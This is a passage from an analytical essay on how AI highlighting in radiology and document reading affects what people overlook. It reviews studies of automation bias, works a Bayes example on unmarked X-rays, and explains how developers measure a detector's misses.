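Readers of long documents have a similar problem, but few experiments have measured how often they overlook unmarked passages. Levy and colleagues (2021) studied clinical experts who annotated text with the help of automated suggestions. The experts corrected bad suggestions but took less initiative in adding their own annotations. The equivalent in a highlighting system would be rejecting false marks but searching less for targets the system missed.

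Qu and colleagues (2023) studied people who checked the categories that a model had assigned to medical articles. Ziadeh and Knoche count this among the studies that found automation bias. They also cite it for the claim that searching text or images is tiring, and that tired users look only at what the AI has highlighted. But the participants were judging the model's categories, so the study is only indirect evidence about whether people overlook unmarked passages.

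*Scim* (Fok, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct test. It describes a program that highlights sentences in scientific papers in four colours, for objectives, novelty, methods and results. In a laboratory study, 19 people skimmed papers to answer multiple-choice questions, using either this program or an ordinary document reader. Only some of the answers were in highlighted sentences.

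| Where the answer was | With Scim | With an ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|
| In a highlight | 93.8 seconds | 127.3 seconds |
| Outside the highlights | 94.8 seconds | 108.0 seconds |

When the answer was outside the highlights, people were slightly faster with Scim than without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fok and colleagues had expected Scim to slow them down. Across both kinds of question, the share of correct first answers was about the same (80% with Scim and 76% without).

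This is good evidence that highlights do not stop people from finding unmarked text when they know it is there. Participants knew from each question that the paper contained an answer, and they had to keep going until they got it right. Omission errors usually happen when people don't know whether the text is there. A lawyer looking for a non-disparagement clause, for example, does not know whether the contract contains one, and nothing prompts them to continue if they stop too early.

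In a second study, 12 students used Scim for two weeks and kept diaries. One wrote that they usually spent more time on the highlighted content and skimmed the rest. Another, who was not very interested in a paper, read the highlights as a summary instead of looking closely at the text. Others read more carefully because of the highlights. One tended to skim results sections, but the highlights there made them slow down and read a few places properly.

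People who tried an early version of Scim felt uneasy when a long passage had no highlights, because they suspected they were missing something important. The researchers responded by spreading the highlights more evenly, so that most paragraphs have at least one, and by letting readers ask for more in any paragraph. The even spread may make readers more comfortable without making them less likely to miss something important. It removes the gaps that had made them suspicious, but a paragraph with three important sentences may still have only one highlighted. The option to ask for more is a better safeguard, but its use varied widely. One participant changed the number of highlights in individual paragraphs 34 times, and four never did.

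### Crowd workers and professionals

Researchers disagree on how common automation bias is. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found it and four that did not, and they attribute much of the difference to the participants and their tasks. By their account, five of the studies that found it used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These workers had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and they had good reason to finish quickly. Two more studies used people with medical knowledge, but on tasks unlike their normal work. The rest used professionals on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence. The four studies that did not find automation bias also used professionals on realistic tasks.

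The breakdown adds up to ten studies (five, two and three), but the list has nine. The list also contains one study twice, so it has only eight, and the breakdown includes two studies that are not on the list. Of the eight listed studies, four used crowd workers, two used mismatched tasks and two used professionals on realistic tasks. The pattern that Ziadeh and Knoche describe still holds after this correction, but it is based on very few studies.

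The four studies that found no automation bias also have little to do with unmarked targets. They concern treatment recommendations, incorrect risk scores, a classifier for breast images and a conversational assistant for usability evaluators. A clinician who rejects a bad treatment recommendation has caught an error that the AI displayed, but might still overlook a nodule that the AI did not mark. Similarly, the experts in Levy's study corrected suggestions but added less of their own.

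In the breast screening experiments, professionals doing familiar work made many omission errors, which contradicts the idea that crowd workers and unrealistic tasks are the main cause. The 19 radiologists in Tuscany and the 10 British readers all worked in screening programmes and read the kind of image they read every day. Both groups reported far fewer unmarked cancers when they had the software's marks.

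Professionals also follow incorrect AI advice. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports on a study in the journal *Radiology* in which such advice made radiologists at every level of expertise perform worse. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the most experienced readers in the simulation by Pesapane and colleagues made biased decisions in 30.0% of the altered cases when they saw no explanation. The least experienced did so more often, so expertise helped only to a limited extent.

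Ziadeh and Knoche may still be right that motivation matters. Kunar's first experiment used paid students, and she excluded one who answered most trials in less than a fifth of a second, too fast to have looked at the image. Radiologists in an experiment also know that no patient depends on their answer. Ciatto and colleagues argue that the experimental setting makes radiologists more alert, because they know they are being tested, and inclines them to report more. The best test would give professionals and crowd workers the same images with the same marks. Without that comparison, the evidence suggests that low motivation can increase automation bias but is not necessary for omission errors.

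### Marks from the start or after a first look

If marks influence people before they have formed their own judgement, showing the marks later should help. Kunar tested this in two experiments with 20 students each. The students had no medical training, so she first taught them to recognise the cancers, which she had copied from real cases onto healthy mammograms.

In the first experiment, the marks were either visible from the start or available on request after the student had given an initial answer. Overall, students missed 26% of the cancers when the marks were visible from the start and 32% when they had to ask for them. However, the false alarm rate was lower with marks on request, at 17% compared with 30%. For cancers that the software left unmarked, the miss rate did not differ reliably between the two arrangements.

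Showing marks only on request failed mainly because the students requested them in only 34% of the trials. They were not significantly more likely to do so when the image contained a cancer, which is unsurprising because someone who has overlooked a cancer sees no reason to check.

In the second experiment, the students always gave an initial answer before seeing the marks, and then answered again. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks were visible from the start, and made no more false alarms. The improvement was greatest when the software had marked the wrong place. This is the best direct evidence for looking at the image unaided first, although it comes from a small group of students. It also fits the result of Du-Crow and colleagues, whose participants looked at the image first and were not significantly worse at finding unmarked targets.

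Looking first without the marks has two weaknesses. People may search less carefully because they know the marks are coming, as the eye movements in Du-Crow's experiment suggest. They may also abandon a correct answer when the software does not support it. In principle, they could easily avoid the second problem by using the marks only to add findings, never to remove them. Ciatto and colleagues assumed in their calculation that radiologists would follow this rule, but their radiologists did not. Makers or regulators can write the rule into the instructions, but users still have to follow it.

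A mammography simulation by Pesapane and colleagues shows how often people change a correct answer. Radiologists saw the AI's advice either before or after their own reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw it first, and wrongly revised a correct first impression in 33.9% when they saw it second. The two figures measure slightly different things, but reading the mammogram first clearly gave little protection against wrong advice. Missing highlights might mislead people less often, because they don't openly contradict the radiologist as a wrong verdict does.

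Ziadeh and Knoche also favour having people look for themselves before they see the AI's output. Citing a study of ophthalmologists by Bach and colleagues (2023), among others, they argue that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming a hypothesis. People who form a hypothesis first and then use the AI to test it can use it more appropriately and decide more accurately.

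The main objection to inspecting each image without marks first is the time it takes, since people must do part of the work again once the marks appear. Bach and colleagues studied what ophthalmologists think of measures against anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first piece of information one sees. Their paper's title quotes the phrase "If I had all the time in the world". Hospitals often buy highlighting software to save time, so they have a reason to show the marks immediately.

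According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, Gommers's team is running further experiments on whether radiologists should see the AI's information as soon as they open a case or only when they ask for it. The team is also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that the software would offer support only where it is likely to help.

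## The argument for telling users what the AI will miss

Ziadeh and Knoche's case for global explanations of highlighting systems has three steps:

1. People can check a highlight by looking at the marked place, so many systems give no reason for it.
2. Searching images or text is tiring, and tired people look only at what the AI has marked.
3. People should therefore know what the AI can locate and what it will probably miss.

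People can check most highlights by looking, and the breast screening experiments support a claim similar to the one about tired users, though fatigue may not have caused the omission errors. But the recommendation also depends on a third claim, that people who know what the AI tends to miss will look for it.

This assumption may hold because knowing what the AI misses can shorten the search, even though it doesn't make users less tired. A tired radiologist may be unwilling to search a whole X-ray again but willing to look along the ribs if that is where the program misses most.

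The recommendation also calls for a particular kind of global explanation, a behaviour description, because only that kind directly covers what the system misses. Ziadeh and Knoche use "global explanation" for lists of the features that weigh most in a model, and for model cards, which describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use. A list of features does not include what the system misses, and a model card may not either.

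### The work cited for the recommendation

For the recommendation, Ziadeh and Knoche cite only Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, a study of email sorting. Thirteen students without a background in computer science read printed emails that software had sorted into four folders. The printouts explained the sorting with rules, keywords or similar messages, and the students could write any corrections on them. Stumpf and colleagues then changed the algorithms to use some of this feedback and tested whether the sorting improved. The aim was to let users correct the software's reasoning, so the study does not support the claim that users should know what an AI will miss.

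The citation is probably misnumbered. Elsewhere the survey uses the same number for a ten-level scale of automation, but that scale comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which has a different number in the reference list. If Ziadeh and Knoche meant to cite that paper here too, the support would still be indirect. Parasuraman and colleagues offer a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They warn that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it, which fits the claim that marks change how people search but isn't evidence that describing the misses helps.

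Elsewhere in the survey, however, Ziadeh and Knoche compare experiments on global explanations and report that people searching text or images do not ask for them, because they can review the material themselves and use the AI only to confirm what they find. This reasoning holds only if people look at all the material, while the argument about fatigue depends on their skipping some of it. Some people may look at everything while others don't, and the same person may do either at different times of day. People may also need the information without asking for it, since someone who has overlooked a target doesn't know that anything is wrong.

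The recommendation therefore has to stand on its own merits, and a small calculation shows what it could achieve.

### How likely a target is when there is no mark

Suppose an X-ray program looks for nodules and for rib fractures. Each occurs in 10% of X-rays, independently of the other. The program marks 95% of the nodules but only 40% of the fractures, and it makes no false marks. These figures are invented. For 1,000 X-rays, they give the following counts:

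| | Nodules | Rib fractures |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with the target | 100 | 100 |
| Target present and marked | 95 | 40 |
| Target present but not marked | 5 | 60 |
| No target and no mark | 900 | 900 |
| Chance of a target when there is no mark | 5/905, or 0.6% | 60/960, or 6.3% |

The last row is an application of Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is the missing mark:

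chance of a target = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

where p is the share of X-rays that contain the target and s is the program's sensitivity to it. The top of the fraction is the share of X-rays with a missed target. The bottom adds the X-rays with no target, all of which are unmarked because the program makes no false marks. For nodules, the result is 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or 0.005/0.905. For fractures, it is 0.06/0.96.

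A doctor who knows only the program's average sensitivity, 67.5%, would calculate about a 3.5% chance (0.0325/0.9325) that an unmarked X-ray contains a missed nodule, and the same chance for a missed fracture. In 1,000 unmarked X-rays, this doctor would expect about 35 of each, but the real numbers are about 6 nodules and 63 fractures. The average gives nearly the right total but no reason to look for one before the other.

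This matters when time is short. Suppose a doctor can search each of those 1,000 X-rays for only one kind of target, and finds 80% of the missed targets of that kind. A doctor who always looks for fractures finds 50 of them. A doctor who knows only the average, and so looks for nodules half the time, finds about 27. The better information nearly doubles the number found without any extra searching.

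To decide where to look, the doctor needs to know how common each target is as well as how sensitive the program is to it. If only 1% of X-rays showed a fracture, the chance of a fracture on an unmarked X-ray would be about 0.6%, the same as for a nodule, even though the program still missed most fractures. The harm of a miss also matters. In the original example, a hidden fracture is about eleven times as likely as a hidden nodule, so the doctor should look for nodules first if overlooking one does more than about eleven times as much harm as overlooking a fracture.

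### Readers who consider why something was highlighted

The doctor in this calculation treats a missing mark as evidence, but many people would not. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares readers who draw conclusions from what an algorithm leaves out with readers who do not. In the paper's model, the algorithm has access to every feature of a case, such as the details in a job application, but can show the reader at most k of them. The highlighting policy, σ, selects which features to show in each case. The reader sees only these features, estimates the others from general knowledge of how often features occur together, and acts on the estimate.

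Guo and Spiess call a reader naive if they use the values of the highlighted features but ignore why the algorithm selected them. A sophisticated reader knows the policy and takes the selection into account as well. If X stands for all the features, I for the selected set and X_I for the values in that set, the two readers hold these beliefs:

naive: P(X | X_I)

sophisticated: P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I)

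A hiring manager who sees an applicant's language skills and hobbies highlighted might assume that the work history is average. A sophisticated manager would suspect that it is unremarkable, because the algorithm would otherwise have highlighted it.

One of their examples shows how much can depend on this difference. Each case consists of a small number, either 0 or 1, and a large number, either 0 or 9. All four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm may show only one of the two numbers. The loss is the squared error of the reader's estimates. One possible policy is to show the small number when their sum is odd and the large number when it is even.

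| Small, large | Number shown | Sophisticated reader's estimate of the other | Naive reader's estimate of the other | Naive reader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | large = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | small = 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 0, 9 | small = 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 1, 9 | large = 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sophisticated reader is always right. When the policy shows a small number of 1, for instance, this reader knows the sum is odd, so the large number must be 0. The naive reader ignores the clue, guesses the average of 0 and 9, and is off by 4.5. The naive reader's average loss is (0.25 + 20.25 + 20.25 + 0.25)/4, or 10.25.

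The best policy for naive readers is to always show the large number. They then have to guess only the small one, and their loss is 0.25. Sophisticated readers also lose 0.25, because the choice of number never varies and so gives them no clue about the small one. This policy therefore raises sophisticated readers' loss by 0.25 and lowers naive readers' loss by 10.

### Why Guo and Spiess would design for naive readers

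The main reason is robustness to differences between readers. Under any policy, a sophisticated reader with accurate general knowledge does at least as well on average as a naive one, so a designer who minimises the naive reader's loss limits the loss for both. A policy that relies on readers being sophisticated does not guarantee this limit.

Computation is another reason. Finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if the features are all yes-or-no and the algorithm can show only one, so no known method solves it in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The problem is hard because the choice of feature signals a group of cases, and the designer has to find the best grouping. For naive readers, the algorithm can take each case separately, try every permitted set of features and keep the one that leads to the best estimate. With 43 features and at most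 three highlights, there are 13,288 sets per case, which a computer can easily check.

Their advice to design for naive readers is cautious, but it can leave sophisticated readers with less information than they could have had. In another of their examples, each number is either 0 or 9. If a policy shows the first number when the two are equal and the second when they differ, a sophisticated reader can work out both. A policy that always shows the first number leaves that reader with a loss of 20.25. Naive readers lose 20.25 under either policy, so the policy that varies which number it shows helps sophisticated readers without hurting naive ones.

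Guo and Spiess also ran simulations with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. A simulated naive reader had to estimate each home's value and other characteristics from a few highlighted features. On a scale where 1 is the loss with no highlights, ten features chosen for each home reduced the loss to 0.16, while ten features that were the same for every home reduced it only to 0.39. The tailored highlights also did better than showing all 43 available features, which left a loss of 0.24. This was possible because the algorithm had each home's real value and could pick features that moved the reader's estimate towards it. A program looking for nodules does not have the right answer in advance, so this advantage over showing every feature would not carry over.

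The simulated sophisticated reader is more relevant to the argument for global explanations. On artificial data that matched the reader's assumptions, taking the selection into account reduced the loss with one highlighted feature from 0.42 to 0.34. On the real homes it raised the loss from 0.39 to 0.44, probably because the assumptions about how features occur together did not fit the housing market. So people who draw conclusions from what is not highlighted can do worse than people who ignore it, unless their assumptions are accurate. A doctor who believes that the program finds nearly all fractures will draw the wrong conclusion from an X-ray with no mark on the ribs.

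Readers in the model can only guess at the features that the algorithm leaves out, whereas a radiologist can look at the whole X-ray. A wrong guess is therefore less serious if the radiologist checks it, and information about misses is useful mainly as a guide to where to look. Guo and Spiess prove that having information of their own never increases sophisticated readers' expected loss, but the proof does not carry over to naive readers. They also assume that readers already have this information, whereas a radiologist has to spend time and effort to get it.

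A naive reader in radiology, who ignores missing marks, would also be fairly safe. This reader would still put the chances of a nodule and of a fracture at 10% each, and would search as carefully as without the program. The danger comes from a reader who treats an unmarked X-ray as clear. Guo and Spiess briefly describe a reader like this, who fills in the most likely value for whatever is missing and then acts as if it were certain. On an unmarked X-ray the most likely value is always "no target", so this reader would find none of the 68 or so targets in 1,000 unmarked X-rays. Guo and Spiess leave the design of highlights for such readers to later work.

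### Learning where an AI goes wrong

People might not need to be told what an AI misses if they could learn the pattern from experience. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people do this. It calls the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the AI's error boundary. Users form a mental model of this boundary, their own idea of when to trust the AI. If that mental model is wrong, they accept bad advice or reject good advice.

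The experiments used a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a program called Marvin. Workers earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing, so accepting advice paid off only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, so the only way to earn money was to learn when Marvin made mistakes. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and excluded those who scored in the bottom quarter.

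Marvin was wrong about every small circle, and one worker learned this in stages. The worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, but kept accepting it on small blue ones and lost money. They then learned to reject it on the blue ones, accepted it again on a red one, and finally treated all small circles alike. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45.

Workers earned more when the error boundary was simple, for example when Marvin failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. With two rules, workers have more to remember, and seeing one kind of mistake doesn't help them discover the other. Earnings also tended to fall when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules of the "red and square" type, and six allow 60.

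Random errors made learning harder still. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and on no others, and workers still improved over time. In another version, it failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and on 15% of the rest. Workers hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action. Part of the reason may be that they had less to gain from learning the pattern. Accepting advice on the remaining objects now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or one cent, compared with four cents when Marvin made no mistakes there.

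The invented X-ray program also has errors on both sides, missing 60% of fractures and 5% of nodules. Doctors would have a harder time than the workers, who found out after every decision whether it was right. A doctor who overlooks an unmarked fracture may never find out. This is a better argument for describing an AI's misses than the one about fatigue, because it also applies to well-rested users. Bansal and colleagues call explanations of error boundaries a promising direction.

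Their results also suggest that a useful description is one users can easily remember, such as "The program misses most rib fractures." A list of twenty combinations of age, body part and image quality would be harder to remember, even if it were more accurate. They therefore advise developers to consider the error boundary when choosing between models, and sometimes to give up a little accuracy for a simpler boundary.

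Users must also be able to recognise the cases that the description names. Bansal and colleagues point out that an AI's errors can look random to people who don't have the information that predicts them. Misses are harder still, because the user has to recognise the kind of case before finding the target. A doctor who learns that the program misses nodules behind the heart can check that area, but a warning about faint nodules is only a reason to look harder everywhere.

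### Users may not apply what they know

A simple and accurate description helps only if people act on it. A doctor may read that the program finds 40% of rib fractures, forget the figure within a week and go on trusting unmarked X-rays. Bansal and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to interpret probabilities and even a system's overall accuracy. Few doctors would work through Bayes' rule between patients, and they can't tell from a sensitivity of 40% alone how many fractures they are overlooking.

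Better wording could solve part of this problem. Readers could act on "About 63 in 1,000 unmarked X-rays have a rib fracture" without doing any calculation. But the number depends on how common fractures are among a hospital's patients, so the maker cannot print one figure for all hospitals. Each hospital would have to work out its own figure from the program's sensitivity and its own patient records.

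A description can be worthwhile even if most people ignore it. In the example with 1,000 unmarked X-rays, doctors who knew only the average found about 27 of the hidden targets, and those who always looked for fractures found 50. If only a quarter of doctors changed their search, doctors would find about 33 targets on average.

A description could also do harm, because learning an AI's strengths can encourage the reliance that the description is meant to prevent. A doctor who reads that the program finds 95% of nodules may stop looking for them, and would then overlook all six that remain in the 1,000 unmarked X-rays. Someone who had never seen the figure might have found a few.

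Reasoning alone cannot show how people will respond, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that experiments with global explanations have produced conflicting results. The objection means that a designer can expect less from a description alone, though it does not refute the argument. It also supports Guo and Spiess's advice, because a threshold that works for users who never read the description also protects those who do.

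### A display that keeps everything visible

A better display might make the description unnecessary. In *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), who are not the team that studied Impetus, start from the same problem as Ziadeh and Knoche, which is that readers can't tell from a summary alone when the AI has left out something important. They propose showing the full text and fading the less important words to grey, while keeping even the lightest words legible. They call a display AI-resilient if people can notice the AI's choices, judge them in context and recover from bad ones.

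Their program, GP-TSM (Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation), asks a language model to delete words that contribute little to a paragraph, without adding or changing any. The program requests eight versions, restores any words that the model changed, and keeps the version with the best combined score for meaning, length, faithfulness to the original wording and grammar. It then repeats the process on the shortened paragraph until the model makes no more cuts. Words that the model cut in the first round appear in the lightest grey, and words that it never cut stay black. At each level, the darker words still form grammatical sentences.

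In the main study, 18 people read three passages of about 450 words from a graduate admissions test and answered four questions on each. They read one passage as plain text, one with GP-TSM and one with an older method that faded common words. Compared with plain text, they gave significantly more correct answers with GP-TSM and significantly fewer with the older method. They finished in about 8 minutes with GP-TSM, compared with 9 minutes 15 seconds with plain text.

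The older method faded about the same share of the words as GP-TSM and kept all of them on the page, yet readers did worse with it than with no fading. So keeping all the text visible gives readers a chance to notice poor emphasis, but does not protect them if they miss it.

The readers' comments support the same conclusion. Twelve of the 18 liked being able to skip words and still get the gist, and one wished they could hide the grey words entirely. Another noticed that the program had faded transition words they needed to follow the logic. As Gu and colleagues argue, this is evidence that readers can spot choices they disagree with, but it comes from one reader and concerns words that recur throughout the text. The study did not measure how often people skipped a grey passage that mattered. As in the laboratory study of Scim, readers also knew from the questions what to look for.

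An earlier test complicates the case for keeping everything visible. A person had checked the language model's output, and some readers had a slider that hid the greyest words. Out of four questions, these readers answered about 0.75 more correctly, on average, than readers of plain text. Hiding words therefore did no measurable harm, although readers could bring them back at any time. The researchers dropped the slider, partly because people can't notice a bad choice in hidden text.

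GP-TSM did not remove the need for explanation either. Two readers wanted to know why some words were grey, and one of them suggested a short message about it. They were asking how the program works, but the same message could also cover what it gets wrong.

Radiologists make omission errors even though highlights leave the whole X-ray visible. A graded display could improve on a contour that appears only above a threshold. In the invented batch of X-rays from the first section, it would show nodule G as a faint patch, but nodule I, which had no score, would still look like healthy lung. A behaviour description can warn doctors about nodules like I, because developers can count such misses by running the program on X-rays with known nodules.

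## How developers measure what a highlighting system misses

To count misses, developers need a test set, which is a collection of images or texts in which experts have marked the targets. They run the system on it and compare its highlights with the experts' marks. A target that matches no highlight is a miss. The count depends on how thoroughly the experts searched and on the rule for matching highlights to targets.

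### When a highlight matches a target

To match boxes, developers usually measure how much the program's box overlaps the expert's. As in D-RISE, they divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard procedure, in which a box matches a target if it has the right label and an IoU above 0.5. Only one box can match each target, and any others on the same target count as false marks.

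Suppose an expert draws a 10 by 10 mm box around a round nodule, and the program draws an identical box 4 mm too far to the right. The boxes share 6 × 10 = 60 mm² and together cover 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 mm², so the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Under the usual rule, this counts as both a miss and a false mark, even though the program's box would still lead a doctor to the nodule.

Other rules would accept the same box. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016), which describes the LUNA16 competition, counts a nodule as found if the distance from the mark to the nodule's centre is no more than the nodule's radius. In the example, the distance is 4 mm and the radius is 5 mm. *Fully Automatic Deep Learning Framework for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Detection* requires only 0.1 on a related measure, which is twice the shared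 area divided by the sum of the two areas. The box scores 120/200, or 0.6.

Stricter matching rules lower a system's score. When Bolya and colleagues raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9 for one detector, the points it lost to unmatched targets rose from 15.3 to 33.2 on a 100-point scale. A fairly lenient rule suits highlighting systems better because a highlight only has to bring a person to the right place. But if any overlap were enough, a single box around both lungs would match every nodule in them.

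For contract clauses, Tekin compared sets of words. A highlight matches the lawyers' passage if at least half of the different words in the two appear in both. Suppose the lawyers marked "This agreement is governed by the laws of Texas", which has nine different words. A highlight on "governed by the laws of Texas" shares six of them, so it scores 6/9, or 0.67, and matches. A highlight on "the laws of Texas" scores 4/9, or 0.44, and the clause counts as missed.

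### Why one overall figure is not enough

Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, tested a commercial program on 200 chest X-rays, 60 of which showed nodules, larger masses or other cloudy areas. Three radiologists marked these areas, and an area counted as a lesion if at least two marked it. Radiologists also rated how hard each lesion was to see. Konica Minolta, one of the program's makers, supported the study.

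The program found 52 of the 65 lesions (80%), including 42 of the 45 distinct ones (93%) but only 10 of the 20 obscure ones (50%). Twelve doctors also read the X-rays without the program. The table shows how many lesions of each kind the program found, and in how many readings the doctors found them.

| Visibility of the lesion | Program | Doctors with under 6 years' experience | Doctors with 6 years or more |
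|---|---|---|---|
| Very subtle | 3 of 9 (33%) | 25 of 54 (46%) | 30 of 54 (56%) |
| Subtle | 7 of 11 (64%) | 20 of 66 (30%) | 39 of 66 (59%) |
| Relatively obvious | 16 of 17 (94%) | 76 of 102 (75%) | 86 of 102 (84%) |
| Obvious | 26 of 28 (93%) | 135 of 168 (80%) | 150 of 168 (89%) |

The program missed 13 lesions, but 12 of these were each found by at least one of the twelve doctors, who searched without its help. Toda and colleagues warn that doctors who see the program's marks from the start may overlook lesions like these. However, a lesion counts as found here even if only one doctor saw it. The experienced doctors found the obscure lesions in only 58% of readings, so a typical doctor would not have found all 12.

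The overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of lesions, so a figure that is correct for the test set can be wrong for hospitals with a different mix. About 31% of the lesions in this test were obscure. The program would find about 72% of lesions in a hospital where half were obscure, and about 89% in one where only a tenth were.

Sensitivity estimates are imprecise when a group contains few lesions. The program found 10 of 20 obscure lesions, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to them runs from about 30% to 70%. It also found 18 of 19 lesions in the middle of the lung but only 24 of 33 in the lower part. A doctor could act on a warning about the lower lung more easily than on one about obscure lesions, but the difference between the two regions may be due to chance because there were so few lesions.

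A system can miss things that people find easy to see. Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues (2025) tested a program that looks for growths inside the airways in *Artificial intelligence for the detection of airway nodules in chest CT scans*. It found 52% of the very subtle tumours, 94% of the subtle ones and 96% of the relatively obvious ones, but only 75% of the 25 most obvious. These large tumours often block an airway so that part of the lung collapses, and they look less like the round nodules that the program had learned to find.

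Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, tested two commercial programs on CT scans of 102 patients with 353 nodules and masses, and found a similar pattern in one of the programs. Fujifilm's program found 89.2% and did worse near the centre of the chest, where its odds of finding a nodule were about a third of its odds elsewhere. Plusman's program found 80.2% and did worse on masses at least 3 cm wide and in patients with ten or more nodules. A hospital that switched programs would have to give its doctors a different warning, and nobody could work out either warning from the overall detection rates.

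### Recall by type of passage

Tekin's contract system found 82.2% of the relevant passages overall. He divided the 41 kinds of clause into three groups by how often they occur in the training data.

| Kinds of clause | Relevant passages | Recall | Passages returned per relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,777 | 84.3% | 5 |
| Medium | 667 | 77.8% | 16 |
| Rare | 199 | 77.9% | 53 |

Recall is only slightly lower for rare clauses, because Tekin set a separate threshold for each kind of clause and aimed for 90% recall each time. But a lawyer looking for a rare clause has to read about ten times as many passages for each relevant one, as the last column shows.

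The results for groups of clauses do not show that the system missed every passage about source code escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a program's code in case the supplier goes out of business. The test had five such passages, all in one contract. None of the contracts that Tekin used to choose thresholds contained an escrow clause, so the system had no threshold for this kind of clause and never highlighted one. A lawyer who knew only the overall recall would take the absence of a highlight as some evidence that a contract had no escrow clause, although it was not evidence of that.

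Language models that look for errors in writing also have uneven recall. *JuICE* (2026) tested them on stories, ideas and advice written by other models for readers in four countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 55% of the errors, GPT-5.5 marked 52% and Claude Opus 4.7 marked 36%. Models tended to overlook errors that depend on cultural knowledge, such as having characters in a story set in Bangladesh meet in a coffee shop instead of at a roadside tea stall. Cultural errors and mistakes of tone together made up 46.5% of the errors native speakers spotted, but only 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 spotted.

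*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) compared models on 54 types of error. The models corrected articles, prepositions, agreement and spelling well, but did poorly at choosing between words such as "big" and "large". A writer can therefore leave spelling to the software and check word choice personally.

### Free-response curves

Each sensitivity given so far applies to a single threshold. A free-response curve plots sensitivity against the average number of false marks per image across a range of thresholds. The three thresholds tried on the invented batch of X-rays in the first section give three points on such a curve.

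Hendrix and colleagues measured these points for their airway program:

| Threshold | False marks per healthy scan | Sensitivity, all nodules | Sensitivity, very subtle tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.496 | 0.06 | 66.3% | 32.8% |
| 0.434 | 0.125 | 71.5% | 45.6% |
| 0.357 | 0.25 | 75.1% | 51.7% |
| 0.274 | 0.5 | 76.1% | 53.6% |
| 0.165 | 1 | 77.4% | 56.5% |

The curve rises quickly and then flattens. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans contain one airway nodule each, a rate within the range that screening studies have found. Lowering the threshold from 0.496 to 0.357 would produce about 210 more false marks for each additional nodule found. Lowering it further to 0.165 would produce more than 3,000 more false marks for each additional nodule. Hendrix and colleagues chose 0.357, where the curve begins to flatten. Even at 0.165 the program missed more than a fifth of the nodules, so a warning about what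 the program misses is still needed at a lower threshold.

Researchers disagree about which part of the curve matters. The LUNA16 competition ranked programs by their average sensitivity at seven rates of false marks, from one in eight scans to eight per scan. *Towards Single-phase Single-stage Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Chest CT Imaging* (2018) prioritizes avoiding misses and proposes averaging only over one, two and four false marks per scan. That seems reasonable for lung nodules, which are common, but airway nodules are much rarer, so even one false mark per scan would add a lot of work for very few additional finds.

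Some makers let users choose the point on the curve. Radiologists can set the rate of false marks in the breast ultrasound software that Lee, Kang and colleagues tested in *Evaluation of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) in Screening Automated Breast Ultrasound* (2022). The default is 0.2 false marks per healthy ultrasound volume. Radiologists can tell from the setting how many false marks to expect, but not how many cancers the software will miss.

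Misses are much harder to measure than false marks. Lee and colleagues followed 846 women for two years, and only five had breast cancer. The software had marked three of the five cancers, a sensitivity of 60% with a confidence interval from about 23% to 88%. The researchers could sort 530 false marks by cause, and found that the most common was a shadow that appears when the scanner doesn't press firmly enough on the breast. But they had only two missed cancers, too few to show any pattern.

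### Sorting errors by type

Developers who have collected enough misses can look for patterns. TIDE, the toolkit by Bolya and colleagues, sorts a detector's errors into six types. To measure how much each type matters, the software corrects only the errors of that type and recalculates the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The table shows the results for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, on everyday photographs. Its score before any corrections was 61.7.

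| Type of error | Definition | Points gained by correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | box overlaps an object of another kind by at least 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Poor position | right label, but an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Wrong label and poor position | wrong label and an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Duplicate | another box has already matched the object | 0.2 |
| Background | box overlaps every object by less than 0.1 | 4.1 |
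| Missed target | no box qualifies as a match, a wrong label or a poor position | 7.0 |

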